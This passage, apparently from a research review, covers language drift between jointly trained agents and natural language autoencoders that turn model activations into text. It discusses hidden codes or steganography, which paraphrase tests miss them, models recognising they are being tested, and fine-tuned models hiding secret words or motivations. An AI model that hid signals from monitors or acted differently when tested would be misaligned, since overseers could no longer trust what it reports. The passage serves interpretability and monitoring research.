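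Co-adaptation is one cause of language drift, in which a model's language moves away from human usage as it trains to succeed at a task. *Towards More Human-like AI Communication* (2023), a review, points out that human languages also drift as speakers adapt to new conventions. But unlike a person, who has to be understood by many other people, the two models only have to understand each other.

### Translating through English

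In *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (2019), Lee, Cho and Kiela measured drift with two small translation networks. One, the writer, translated French into English, and the other, the reader, translated that English into German. Each first learned its task from translated TED talks, so the writer's messages began as ordinary English.

Lee and colleagues then trained the two together on about 30,000 image captions that exist in all three languages. The reader learned to make the correct German caption more probable, and the writer's reward was

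log P(correct German caption | English message)

This reward does not depend on the English captions, which the researchers used only to score the messages afterward. They also capped each message at the length of the French sentence, because the writer otherwise tended to repeat the same token.

The scores below are BLEU scores, which run from 0 to 100 and measure how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human translation. The last two rows use a language model trained on encyclopedia text and image captions.

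| Joint training | English messages | German output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.2 | 16.3 |
| Reader only, writer unchanged | 27.2 | 22.4 |
| Both, task reward alone | 12.4 | 24.5 |
| Both, plus language-model likelihood | 23.6 | 27.7 |
| Both, plus likelihood and images | 24.8 | 28.1 |

With the task reward alone, the German score rose by 8 points and the English score fell by 15. Training only the reader raised the German score by 6 points, and letting the writer change as well added the other 2, so most of the German gain did not require any change to the English.

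One message about an old man in a black jacket began "a old teaching black watching on the table" and then repeated "table" several times. The message omits the word "man", but the German output correctly mentions an older man. Harmless rewording can also lower BLEU, but this message is not a rewording.

### Likelihood preserved grammar better than meaning

To keep the messages closer to English, Lee and colleagues also rewarded the writer for fluency, as scored by a separate language model. This nearly doubled the English score, and the German score rose too. In most of the prompt searches, a fluency penalty made the text less effective. Here the fluency reward may have helped because the writer learns by trial and error from a vocabulary of about 20,000 tokens, and the reward keeps its messages near language the reader already understands.

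The fluency term mostly improved the writer's use of grammatical words. Lee and colleagues counted how often the writer produced a word that appears in the human translation. Adding the fluency term raised this rate from 22% to 55% for "to" and from 57% to 72% for determiners such as "the". The rate barely changed for nouns (38% to 39%) and verbs (17% to 18%), and it fell for adjectives (32% to 21%). A language model can predict that a sentence needs a determiner without seeing the French, but not which noun would translate the French.

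In the jacket example, the writer trained with the fluency term produced "a old man in a jacket looking on the table", which reads much better but no longer mentions that the jacket is black. The writer also added many stray quotation marks, which are common in the language model's training text and so probably increased its reward.

The last row of the table adds visual grounding, which ties words to what they describe in an image. A ranking model trained on human captions scored how well each English message matched the captioned picture, and the writer's reward increased with this score. The figures for nouns, verbs and adjectives rose to 43%, 26% and 33%. The language model assigned these messages slightly lower probability than those from the writer trained with the fluency term alone, but they were closer to the human translations.

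The "punk" example comes from one of the trained networks. The writer used "punk" in 15 of the 35 test captions where the human translation had "child", and the reader correctly translated it as "Kind". Nothing in the training data connected the two words. Lee and colleagues found such swaps with the task reward alone and, less often, with the fluency term, but found none with grounding.

The ranking model was trained on human data and stays fixed, so the pair cannot teach it a private meaning of "punk". But a stronger optimizer might still find text that it wrongly scores as a match, like Song and colleagues' semantic collisions. Images also improved BLEU only modestly, adding 1.1 to 2.0 points to the English score depending on the language model. With a language model trained only on captions, the score was 25.1 without images, higher than the 23.7 with images and a language model trained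 on encyclopedia text.

### An image game with human listeners

BLEU compares messages with a reference text, but it does not test whether a person could use them. Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020) tested this directly in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*. A speaker sees two cartoon scenes and sends a message about one of them, the target. A listener sees the same scenes and has to pick the target. Both agents gain a point for a correct pick and lose one for a mistake.

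Most of their speakers began as captioning models, which had learned to describe one image at a time. The researchers trained each speaker together with its own listener, then gave its messages to people, collecting 400 human judgments per speaker. These are the success rates on pairs of similar scenes, where guessing would give 50%:

| Speaker | Listener trained with it | People |
|---|---|---|
| Reward alone, no English to start with | 98% | 50% |
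| Captioning model, no reward | 77% | 78% |
| Captioning model retrained on the reward | 82% | 62% |
| The same, with a KL penalty | 79% | 69% |
| Frozen captioning model, with a network that picks among its captions | 92% | 81% |
| The same, but the network predicts the listener's choice | 83% | 86% |

The speaker that started without English did best with its own listener, but people could only guess from its messages. Retraining a captioning model on the reward helped its partner but made the captioning model less useful to people. A KL penalty recovered less than half of that loss, so people still did better with the original captioning model, even though it had never seen the second image.

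The two speakers with frozen captioning models worked much better. For each target, the captioning model wrote 20 captions, and training affected only which one the speaker chose, so the captions stayed close to normal English.

### Structural, semantic and pragmatic drift

Lazaridou and colleagues distinguish three kinds of drift. One is structural drift, a loss of grammar or fluency, which they measure by the log-probability of a message under an ordinary language model. The average was −8.6 for the captioning model, −11.8 for the speaker retrained with a KL penalty, and −442 for the speaker retrained without one. One message from the speaker without the penalty began "it is camping camping" and kept repeating the last word.

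Semantic drift is a change in what words refer to. One speaker wrote "the tent is in the tree" about a tent on the ground, apparently using "tree" for "ground". To detect drift, Lazaridou and colleagues score each message with a language model that also takes the target image as input, and they count the words the message shares with human captions of the image. Bad grammar also lowers the language model's score, so a low score alone does not show that the words have changed meaning.

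Pragmatic drift is a difference between how a person and the trained listener interpret a message. Lazaridou and colleagues measure it by subtracting the human success rate from the trained listener's. In one game the speaker sent "Mike has a hat", which was true of both images. A person had to guess which was the target, but the trained listener picked correctly. The agents might have used the sentence to mean that Mike has a yellow hat, or that the target image is darker.

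### How true sentences can carry a private convention

A scene usually has several true captions, and pragmatic drift can arise from how the speaker chooses among them. Suppose Mike has a hat and stands beside a tent in both scenes. The speaker could mention the hat when the target is the brighter scene and the tent when it is the darker one. Every message would pass checks for grammar and truth, but the choice of caption would be a hidden signal that identifies the target.

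A choice among five captions can carry up to 2.3 bits, which is more than enough for such a signal because identifying one of two scenes takes only one bit. The listener also has to learn the convention, which it can do if it trains with the speaker.

Lazaridou and colleagues tested this by having the speaker choose among captions that people had written for the target, which ruled out bad grammar and almost all false statements. They then let the reward change more and more of the two agents:

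| What the reward could change, besides the listener's language network | Trained listener | People |
|---|---|---|
| The choice of caption | 88% | 92% |
| Also the speaker's image network | 92% | 90% |
| Also both agents' image networks | 96% | 88% |

As more parts could adapt, the trained listener improved while people's success rate fell slightly, from 92% to 88%. If each human figure comes from about 400 judgments, as in the main comparison, that drop is only about two standard errors. The growing gap between the listener and people is more convincing than the drop. People still succeeded 88% of the time, so they could understand most of what the messages conveyed.

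The gap can understate pragmatic drift because people understood ordinary captions better than the trained listener did. The gap therefore starts below zero, and a gap of zero could already reflect some private conventions.

One remedy is to keep the listener fixed. Lazaridou and colleagues trained a listener on well-chosen human captions, froze it, and used it to reward new speakers. With a speaker that picks directly among captions, human success rose from 81% to 86%. The frozen listener succeeded 93% of the time, so it still got more from the messages than people did. It could not learn a new convention, but the speaker could learn its quirks, just as a search program can exploit a fixed model. With another speaker, which kept training on human captions throughout, human success fell slightly, from 71% to 68%.

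### Seeded iterated learning

Freezing the listener also prevents it from learning anything useful. Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, let both agents adapt, but regularly pass the writer's language on to a student that sees only a little of it. In the French–English–German game, each round has four steps:

1. Copy the current writer and reader. The copies become the teachers, and the originals are the students.
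2. Train the two teachers together on the translation task for 4,000 steps.
3. Have the teacher writer translate French sentences into English, and train the student writer to imitate the translations for just 200 steps.
4. Train the student reader for 300 steps on the student writer's English, leaving the student writer unchanged.

The next round starts from these students. The idea comes from research on how languages pass between generations. A learner who gets only a small sample of a language tends to pick up its regular patterns and miss its oddities, so brief imitation should transfer the teachers' progress and drop much of their drift. In most rounds, a separate language model did assign a higher probability to the student's English than to its teacher's.

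Lu and colleagues started from networks that scored 29.4 for English and 15.7 for German. Training on the task reward alone raised the German score to 27.1 but lowered the English score to 14.5. Seeded iterated learning raised the German score to 28.3 and kept the English score at 29.4.

To check meaning, the researchers had an image model use each English message to find its picture among 20. It succeeded 21.9% of the time before joint training, 9.7% after training on the reward alone, and 21.7% after seeded iterated learning. The method made the English more fluent and preserved its link to the images, but did not improve that link. The imitation step does not check meaning, so if the teachers always used "punk" for "child", a student could learn that like any other regular pattern.

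The English stays stable only while the rounds continue. When Lu and colleagues stopped the rounds and continued with ordinary joint training, the English score began to drop sharply, while the German score kept improving. Rare words also caused errors. For a caption about a man in a harness climbing a rock wall, the writer produced "a man that the datawall of the datad". The original network had also done badly on this caption, producing "a man named after a rock man", so drift was not the only problem.

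In a study with 22 people, participants who could see the French preferred the method's English to the reward-only writer's in 88% of comparisons. They preferred it to the original network's English in 60%, a preference that could be due to chance.

A simpler remedy, supervised self-play, keeps training the writer on human translations during the joint training. At its best setting, it scored 29.7 for English and 27.4 for German, nearly as good as seeded iterated learning. But *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020) reports that the English score of supervised self-play suddenly collapsed after about 150,000 steps. Around that point, the task and the human translations began pushing the writer's weights in opposite directions. Seeded iterated learning did not collapse, but its writer became worse at predicting human translations.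 Training the teachers on the human translations avoided the collapse and made this decline smaller.

### Training on several tasks at once

In *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift*, Jacob, Lewis and Andreas (2021) make private conventions less useful by giving one reader several writers with different tasks. They first analyze a small game in which an instructor sees a triangle or a square and sends "push red" or "push blue", and an executor then pushes a button. The reward depends on the shape and the button but not on the words.

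Let I be the probability that the instructor names the right button, and E the probability that the executor pushes the button named. Training changes them at rates proportional to

change in I: E − ½

change in E: I − ½

Suppose E starts at 0.6 and I at 0.3. The executor usually obeys, so I starts rising at a rate of 0.1. But the instructor usually names the wrong button, so E starts falling at a rate of 0.2. E drops below ½ before I rises above it, and both then fall to zero. The instructor now always names the wrong button and the executor always pushes the other one, so the pair earns the full reward with the words' meanings reversed. Jacob and colleagues prove that this happens whenever I and E add up to less than 1 at the start.

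Suppose we add a second instructor whose task pairs the shapes with the opposite buttons. If it starts with the same habits as the first, it names the right button 70% of the time in its own task. At first, the two instructors' effects on the executor cancel out. But the executor still obeys more than half the time, so both instructors learn to name the right button. The executor then gains by obeying them more often. In this game, the words' meanings cannot reverse as long as the executor starts out obeying more than half the time and both instructors start with the same habits.

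The proof covers only agents with one adjustable number each and two exactly opposed tasks. Jacob and colleagues also tested the idea in a strategy game, MiniRTS, where an instructor picks one of 500 common human instructions, such as an order to build a certain unit, and an executor controls the army. Structural drift is impossible because the sentences are fixed. Both agents first learned from recorded human games and then trained to win. In the multitask version, three instructors shared one executor, each playing under different rules about which units are strong against which.

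After the same number of games per set of rules, the single-task pair won 65.7% of games under the original rules, and the multitask pair won 76.5%. To test for drift, the researchers replaced each executor's instructor with one that had learned only from the human games, and the win rates fell to 48.4% and 60.7%. The researchers interpret the multitask executor's lead as a sign of less drift. However, the two win rates fell by similar amounts (17 and 16 percentage points), so the multitask executor may just have been the better player.

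Jacob and colleagues tested drift more directly by checking which unit the executor built after an instruction that named one. For each type of unit, they computed the probability of building a different one, then added up these probabilities. The total was 2.98 for the single-task executor and 1.98 for the multitask one. Training on several tasks reduced this measure of drift by a third, whereas in the small game it had eliminated drift.

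Some of the remaining errors may be useful in all three versions of the game. Spearmen are slightly stronger than swordsmen under the original rules, so an executor that builds spearmen when told to build swordsmen wins a little more often. Training on several tasks discourages a private meaning only if that meaning hurts performance in at least one of them.

### Language-model agents trained together

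These experiments used small networks and narrow tasks. Today's language models start with much better English, but they are often trained with similar rewards. *Turning Multi-Agent Communication into Token-Level Credit with On Policy Self Distillation* (2026) describes many current methods as giving agents a single score for the task's outcome or for their communication. Such a score need not depend on whether a person could understand the messages.

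In *Optima*, Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3 8B to play both agents in a conversation. In one task, each agent received half the facts needed to answer a question. The reward favored correct answers, short conversations and text to which the original model assigned high probability. On one set of questions, trained agents scored 74.2 for overlap with the correct answer and used about 55 tokens per conversation, while untrained agents that debated in ordinary language scored 25.9 and used 544.

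When Chen and colleagues removed the likelihood term, the score fell to 66.7 and the conversations shrank to 38 tokens. The agents often left out necessary information and tended to make things up. As in the translation game, rewarding fluency improved both the text and the result. But these errors are milder than using "teaching" for "man", and the reward for brevity may explain much of the problem. On multiple-choice science questions, removing the likelihood term lowered the score by less than one point.

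Sarkar, Xia and colleagues (2025) tied the messages to facts about the world in *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Their agents played a version of *Among Us*, a game in which a group must work out which player is an impostor. Listeners were trained to predict the impostor after every message, and speakers were rewarded when their messages made other players' beliefs more accurate. The agents learned to accuse suspects and offer evidence, and they won twice as often as agents trained with standard reinforcement learning.

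Messages must be informative to earn this reward, but their words need not keep their usual meanings. If the agents used "the kitchen was empty" to mean that the green player is guilty, listeners who had learned the convention would predict the impostor just as well. The images in the translation game were a stronger safeguard because a model outside the pair checked whether the words matched them.

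The basic cause of drift still applies to modern models. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) cites the translation game to argue that readable communication does not necessarily stay readable when agents train for joint performance. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) found drift in the reasoning text of small modern models trained individually. Even without joint training, similar models can understand each other better than dissimilar ones do. *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found this when researchers prompted image-and-text models to invent their own language variants.

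It is less clear how far the language of modern agent teams drifts. A strong language model has less need to invent words, so severe structural drift seems less likely than in 2019. But pragmatic drift can happen without invented words or bad grammar. Win rates and answer scores would not reveal it, because they measure how well the agents understand each other, and private conventions can raise them.

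## Descriptions trained to reconstruct a model's internal state

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the writer and reader they trained on internal states, taken together, a natural language autoencoder. Anthropic introduced the method in May 2026. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input into a code and then rebuilds the input from the code. The code is normally a short list of numbers, but here it is a few short paragraphs of English.

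The input is an activation, which here means the whole vector of numbers at one layer for one token and can have thousands of entries. Anthropic's announcement of the method, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), explains that nobody knows what an activation encodes, so researchers cannot check a description against the right answer and instead judge it by how well the activation can be reconstructed from it.

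Fraser-Taliente and colleagues credit Chalnev with independently developing a closely related method, cycle-consistent activation oracles. Cycle consistency is the idea that translating a text into another language and back should produce something close to the original. Chalnev's method also starts from supervised examples, then trains a writer and a reader to reconstruct activations under a KL penalty.

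### From numbers to words and back

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues leave the model under study, called the target, unchanged. They take its activations from one layer, about two-thirds of the way through the network in their main experiments, and make two copies of the model.

One copy becomes the writer, which the researchers call the activation verbalizer. They prompt it to describe a vector, and the prompt contains a placeholder token. They replace the placeholder's vector with the activation, so the writer receives the activation as if it were a word. The writer then produces four or five short passages, fewer than 500 tokens in all.

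The other copy becomes the reader, or activation reconstructor, and keeps only the layers up to the one under study. The reader processes the description, and a learned transformation turns the reader's state at the last token into an estimate of the original activation. The reader never receives the text that the target was processing.

Training minimizes the reconstruction loss:

loss = average of ‖h − reader(z)‖²

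Here h is the activation, z is the description that the writer produced from it, and ‖ ‖² is the sum of the squared differences over all the entries. The researchers scale every activation to length 1 first, so only its direction matters. They report results as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − loss / average of ‖h − mean activation‖²

Suppose that guessing the mean activation every time gives an average squared error of 0.50, and the reader's is 0.15. The FVE is then 1 − 0.15/0.50, or 0.70. An FVE of 0 means the reader does no better than guessing the mean, and 1 means a perfect reconstruction.

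The loss doesn't measure readability or meaning, so gibberish or a fluent paragraph on the wrong subject would get a perfect score if the reader could reconstruct the model's internal state from it exactly.

### The warm start and what follows it

An unmodified copy of the target responds with nonsense when given an activation in place of a word, because it has never received one before. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore give both models a warm start, a period of ordinary training on examples before reinforcement learning begins. They cut off passages at random points and had Claude Opus 4.5 list the four or five features a language model would most need to predict what comes next. The writer learns to produce this list from the target's activation at the cut, and the reader learns to produce the activation from the list.

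One passage describes the arrest of Korean officials in 1519 and breaks off in the middle of the title "Annals of the Joseon Dynasty". Claude's list includes the need to complete the title, the formal style of a historical chronicle and an upcoming account of a cabinet meeting. Claude had the passage but not the activation, so these examples are guesses about a model's internal state based on its input.

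The warm start typically gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. In reinforcement learning, the writer produces descriptions of many activations, and training makes those with a low reconstruction error more probable. At each step, the reader also learns to rebuild the activations from the latest descriptions. In the models that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluated, the FVE rises to between 0.6 and 0.8, increasing by roughly the same amount each time the training steps double. For the open model Gemma-3-27B, this stage took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors and raised the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71.

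In early experiments without the warm start, some runs degenerated into garbled text while the FVE went up, so better reconstruction alone doesn't keep the models writing in English. With the warm start, the descriptions even kept the layout of Claude's summaries, short paragraphs with bold headings, to the end of training. The KL penalty presumably helped.

The descriptions became more informative during training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested them on five tasks with known answers, such as inferring a user's occupation from context, and scores rose for all three Claude models they studied. Some gains were small, such as a rise from 83% to 86% for Claude Opus 4.6 on one classification task.

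### Rewriting the descriptions to look for hidden signals

To test whether the pair had developed a code, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote the descriptions, gave the new versions to the reader and measured how much the FVE fell. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French each caused only a small drop, which did not grow over training. Translation should have removed most of a code based on particular English words, and shuffling should have destroyed one based on the order of the points.

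Two other rewrites reduced the FVE substantially. One removed contradictory claims to make the description coherent, and the other compressed it to two or three sentences. These reductions may also have grown late in training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues do not consider this clear evidence of steganography, because both rewrites remove openly stated content. This is reasonable, but for the same reason neither rewrite can rule out a hidden signal.

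Contradictory claims can help the reader even when the text contains no hidden code. Suppose the writer cannot tell which of two cities a passage mentions, and the activations for the two cities are a distance D apart. If the writer names one city at random and the reader reconstructs the activations for that city, the squared error is zero half the time and D² the other half, which averages D²/2. If the writer names both cities and the reader reconstructs the midpoint, the squared error is always D²/4. Naming both cities therefore halves the average error, even though one of the two claims is always false. A rewrite that keeps only one of the cities would lose this benefit.

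Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find little evidence of steganography in their models, but they think enough optimization would probably produce it eventually, because both models are flexible enough to learn a code. They think the warm start kept it from appearing immediately. Early in training, the writer can presumably improve a lot by describing the activation better in plain English. Once those gains become scarce, a private code might be an easier way to improve.

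### Worse prose and false details

The writing got steadily worse over training, which is unsurprising because nothing rewards good prose. Part of the decline may come from the logarithm that the researchers applied to the writer's reward, originally to reduce the influence of a few very large errors. In informal experiments without it, training was slower, but the prose was considerably better at the same FVE.

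The descriptions also contain many false claims, and their proportion stayed roughly constant during training. For a couplet about a carrot, one description quoted "Wearing my white jacket", which appears nowhere in the text. The general theme is more often right than the details. For a passage about a historical dynasty, for example, a description may name a king the passage never mentions. Claims that recur in the descriptions of neighboring tokens are more likely to be true, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues look for repeated themes and give little weight to single details.

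They also deleted claims one at a time. Removing a true claim generally hurt reconstruction more than removing a false one, and removing a false claim related to the text hurt more than removing an unrelated one. The trends were noisy, but they suggest that some false claims carry information, as when a description names the wrong king but the reader can still infer which dynasty the passage is about.

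This limits what the paraphrase and translation tests can show, because a good paraphrase preserves what a description says, including anything false. Suppose the pair had come to use a white jacket as a sign of casual verse, much as the translation agents used "punk" for a child. The jacket would still be there after the description was paraphrased, its bullet points reordered or its text translated into French, and the reader would still decode it. The tests are therefore much better at detecting codes in the wording than codes in the choice of details. To find codes in the details, an experimenter could replace false details with other false details on the same theme and see whether the reconstruction changes.

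### From "rabbit" to "mouse"

Editing a description is another way to test whether its meaning matters. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model usually ends the second line with "rabbit", and the description of its activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit.

The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout the description, along with "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran the original and edited descriptions through the reader and took the difference between the two resulting vectors, Δ. They then added this difference to the target's activation at the line break:

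new activation = h + α × ‖h‖ × Δ/‖Δ‖

When α, which sets the strength of the change, was 0.5 or higher, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The intervention succeeded only about half the time, and some results were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

People chose this edit for its meaning, and its effect on the target matched that meaning, even though the target had taken no part in the training. That would be surprising if the description worked mainly through a private code. However, the edited description contained the word "mouse", so the edit might only have made the model more likely to write that word anywhere.

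A second experiment avoids this problem. A user asked for a random odd number, but the model's instructions included a formula that rewarded even ones, and the model almost always gave an even number. The researchers edited the descriptions to say that even numbers were penalized instead of rewarded. Adding the resulting difference to the activation made odd answers more common, and it worked better than adding a random vector. The edit changed the model's choice without naming any number to give. However, the tendency to give even numbers was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

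Replacing the activation completely is a stricter test than adding a difference. When the researchers replaced the original activation with the reader's version of the mouse description, the rhyme in Opus 4.6 did not change. The same replacement consistently produced "mouse" in an older model, Claude Haiku 3.5, at the layer where earlier work had located rhyme planning.

### Identifying a state without explaining it

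A description can contain enough information to identify an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, illustrate this with an imagined description, which says that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The list of words may be enough to reconstruct the activation. If so, the reconstruction would be about as good if the claim about bad news were deleted or replaced with a claim that the model is estimating the user's social class.

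They contrast this with an earlier experiment on Claude Haiku 3.5. Researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas and found an internal feature that seemed to represent Texas. When they replaced it with a feature for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If the original feature had not represented Texas, the replacement would probably not have produced that answer. A reconstruction score does not include such a test of what an activation does.

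One reply is that the rabbit and reward edits were successful tests of this kind. Šekrst and Geld accept that the edited words changed the reconstruction, but point out that showing what the change did took a separate experiment on the target. A false word that led to the same vector would have received the same reconstruction score. They also question how much the reward experiment established, because the activation could be a belief about rewards, a record of the instructions or a tendency toward a certain output, and each would respond to the edit in the same way.

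The disagreement matters most for claims that nobody can check. Anthropic reports that the descriptions indicated Claude recognized the test on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, compared with less than 1% of ordinary conversations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues corroborated this kind of measurement by showing that it tended to fall when they made test prompts more realistic and rose when they added a vector associated with being tested. Šekrst and Geld reply that a state representing artificial prompts or a benchmark's format would respond in the same way, even if the model had no belief about being tested.

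Another reply is that a description can suggest a useful hypothesis even if it is not a reliable explanation. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before the model wrote any, so researchers looked for and found training examples that paired translated prompts with untranslated answers. In a test on a model that Anthropic had given a hidden motivation, an automated investigator without access to the training data identified the motivation in 12% to 15% of attempts with descriptions and in less than 3% without them. Šekrst and Geld agree that the method can generate hypotheses, but note that independent checks are hardest to find for strategic deception and hidden goals, where people most want to use it.

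### One wrong claim among many true ones

In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) measured the gap between identifying an activation and describing it correctly, using published writer and reader models for the open model Qwen2.5-7B and activations from 40 conversations. The reader turned each candidate description into a vector, and the candidate whose vector was closer to the real activation counted as the better match.

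The writer's description of a conversation won all 320 comparisons with descriptions of other conversations. Denamganaï then had another model change a single claim in a description, for example from trademark compliance to copyright compliance. The original beat these altered versions only 60.2% of the time. With 35 conversations, the 95% interval runs from 47% to 73%, which includes the 50% expected by chance.

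The size of the errors explains why. The reader's reconstruction was already about 22 degrees from the real activation. On average, the false claim moved it 0.06 degrees further away, while a light paraphrase that kept every claim moved it 1.78 degrees further. For vectors of equal length, the squared error is proportional to 1 − cos(angle), so the false claim raises the loss by about 0.5% and the paraphrase by about 17%, and an optimizer choosing between the two would choose the false claim.

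Denamganaï had to assume that the writer's own description was true, which is doubtful because such descriptions contain many false claims. Some alterations may have replaced one error with another, which would push the result toward chance. The experiment also covers only claims about the conversation, which anyone could check by reading it, and not claims about the model's plans or beliefs.

As a remedy, Denamganaï suggests adding a term to the objective that rewards the pair for telling true descriptions from closely matched false ones. Šekrst and Geld would have researchers test a sample of the claims by intervening on the model, and report what identifies an activation separately from what supposedly explains it. They also want the rate of false claims published alongside the descriptions, with stricter checks where a mistake would do serious harm. For the intervention, researchers could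 reuse the method from the rabbit experiment. They would edit the explanatory claim and check whether the reconstruction changes. If it does, they would add the difference between the two reconstructions to the activation and observe the model's behavior.

### Text inversion

A writer could also score well by working out what text the target was processing and repeating it. The reader is a copy of the target's first layers, so it will tend to reach a similar state if it processes the same words. Such a description would be legible, but people would learn nothing from it that they couldn't learn by reading the input.

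*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* calls this shortcut text inversion. Activation oracles are language models trained, mostly by predicting nearby tokens, to answer questions about another model's activations. The paper describes three tasks on which recovering the nearby text would not help, and the oracles performed at or near chance on all three. For example, when asked for the answer to an arithmetic problem before the model had written it, an oracle gave the same few numbers regardless of the problem. Natural language autoencoders have a different training objective, so they may not fail in the same way, but they could also take this shortcut.

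Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions sometimes quote the input word for word. They argue that a description cannot reproduce the whole input in their setup, because the inputs are longer than the descriptions. But copying part of the input can still recover much of the internal state. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained a reader on only the last 12 tokens of the input, and it reached an FVE of 0.64. They were studying a version of the method in which the writer receives activations from 12 consecutive tokens. Its descriptions reached about 0.8 and contained, on average, a run of 11.2 tokens copied from the input, compared with 2.8 for the standard version. The copying did not noticeably lower the scores on their other tests.

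There is good evidence that descriptions can include information about a model that is missing from its input. In *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) used copies of four open models that had been further trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. The word was "moon", "ship" or "snow", depending on the copy. The researchers gave the copies the same prompts, which contained none of these words, and used writers trained only on the original models to describe the copies' internal states. The descriptions named the copy's own secret word at 12% to 25% of the prompt positions, and another copy's word at no more than 2.8%.

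The prompts were identical, so text inversion cannot explain the difference. The writers' own knowledge cannot explain it either, because they could not have learned the secrets in training. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) went further by describing the difference between a secret-keeping copy's activations and the original model's. This recovered the secret word for most of the copies.

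Bazzani and Mossing provide weaker evidence, using information that a model doesn't report well. They asked Qwen3-8B to guess an author's age group or native language, or the period in which a book was written. For nearly all of the 32 wordings of the question, Qwen was more accurate when given descriptions of its own activations than when given the text itself. But Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the text alone, so a stronger model could find the clues in the text. The descriptions seem to have made those clues easier for Qwen to use.

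### A code that related models share

The writer, the reader and the target all start as copies of one model, so a phrase might have an association for all three that no person would notice, perhaps because of a coincidence in their training data. This code would exist from the start, so the writer and reader wouldn't need to develop it by adapting to each other. A paraphrase by a closely related model might even preserve it.

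Denamganaï expected to find a private dialect and mostly did not. When a model that had not trained with the pair reworded the descriptions, the reconstruction typically moved by only 2.1% of the distance between it and the reconstruction for another conversation. Shuffling the words moved it by 15.2%. Denamganaï concludes that any conventions the pair shares concern word order rather than word choice. But shuffling the words of an English paragraph also destroys much of its ordinary meaning, so the larger loss isn't good evidence of a private convention.

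The descriptions could still rely partly on a code. About 5% of the rewordings moved the reconstruction by more than a quarter of the distance to another conversation, and Denamganaï could not identify these by reading them. Also, the model that reworded the descriptions belongs to the same Qwen2.5-7B family as the model that wrote them, so the two may share some associations.

One proposal is to have an unrelated model, or several in turn, paraphrase every description during training before the reader receives it. The writer would be rewarded only for information that survives the paraphrasing, so training would discourage hidden signals instead of leaving researchers to look for them afterward. Paraphrasing would probably add little to the computation required, since the method already trains two full language models.

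Paraphrasing could remove most of a signal hidden in the wording. Suppose the writer hides one bit in the choice between two synonyms, and the paraphraser leaves the word alone 10% of the time and otherwise picks one of the two at random. The reader then receives the wrong synonym 45% of the time, so the choice carries at most about 0.007 bits, and fifty such choices carry at most about a third of a bit in total. Much more would get through if the paraphraser came from the same model family as the writer and tended to keep the writer's choice, which is a reason to use several unrelated models.

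Paraphrasing is much less effective against a code that depends on the content rather than the wording. If a false detail about a white jacket carries one bit, a faithful paraphraser will preserve nearly all of that information. Blocking codes in the wording might even push the pair toward codes in the content, because only those would still increase the reward. A paraphraser can also lose legitimate details, such as an exact number or an unusual name, and the writer would then have less reason to include them.

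Training against paraphrasers would also make the paraphrase test less informative. A small loss after rewording is evidence against a code partly because nobody selected for that result. If training selects for it, the pair will pass whether its descriptions have become legible or it has moved its signals into their content. Researchers would need to keep at least one other test out of training, such as replacing or deleting individual claims.

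### Better reconstruction and less useful descriptions

More training does not always make a pair's descriptions more useful, even if the pair never develops a code. Bazzani and Mossing followed 12 training runs on Qwen3-8B, three for each of four versions of the method. Every run used a warm start and a KL penalty, and limited descriptions to 150 tokens. Scores on every test improved greatly during the first 100 of the 500 rounds of reinforcement learning.

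After that, the descriptions continued to get better at revealing secret words and at naming concepts that the researchers had added to the activations. They did not improve at indicating an author's age or at showing whether a misleading hint had caused the model to give a wrong answer. Scores fell on two tests, although reconstruction was still improving. One test measured whether the description of an activation just before the answer to a math problem mentioned a plausible method of solving it. The other measured whether descriptions indicated the historical period of a book.

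Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the declining information was present in the activations but contributed little to reconstruction. A 150-token description has limited space, so details that lower the loss more can displace this information. Identifying the last few words of the input may reduce the error more than identifying the century it was written in. For the scores that stayed flat, they suggest that the activations may contain little of the information those scores measure.

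They also tried to reduce false claims by adding a second reward. Claude Opus 4.8 compared each description with the input and several possible continuations, then scored its accuracy from 1 to 9. When they used this reward throughout training, false claims became less common, but the descriptions became vague. One input was an announcement about Korean language courses that mentioned gift cards from Cornell. The standard description wrongly placed the event at Berkeley and Loyola Chicago. The description from the pair trained for accuracy mentioned only an academic event involving Korean language or culture in a "likely university setting".

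To guard against this, the instructions told Claude to give almost no credit for statements that were true but uninformative. They also told it to penalize incorrect details heavily, so a writer that often gets details wrong could still score higher by leaving them out. Bazzani and Mossing had more success when they added the reward only for a final 50 rounds. The proportion of accurate claims rose substantially, and the vagueness score increased only from 3.2 to 3.6, but the descriptions became less likely to mention the concepts that the researchers had added to the activations.

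## Chains of thought shaped by reinforcement learning

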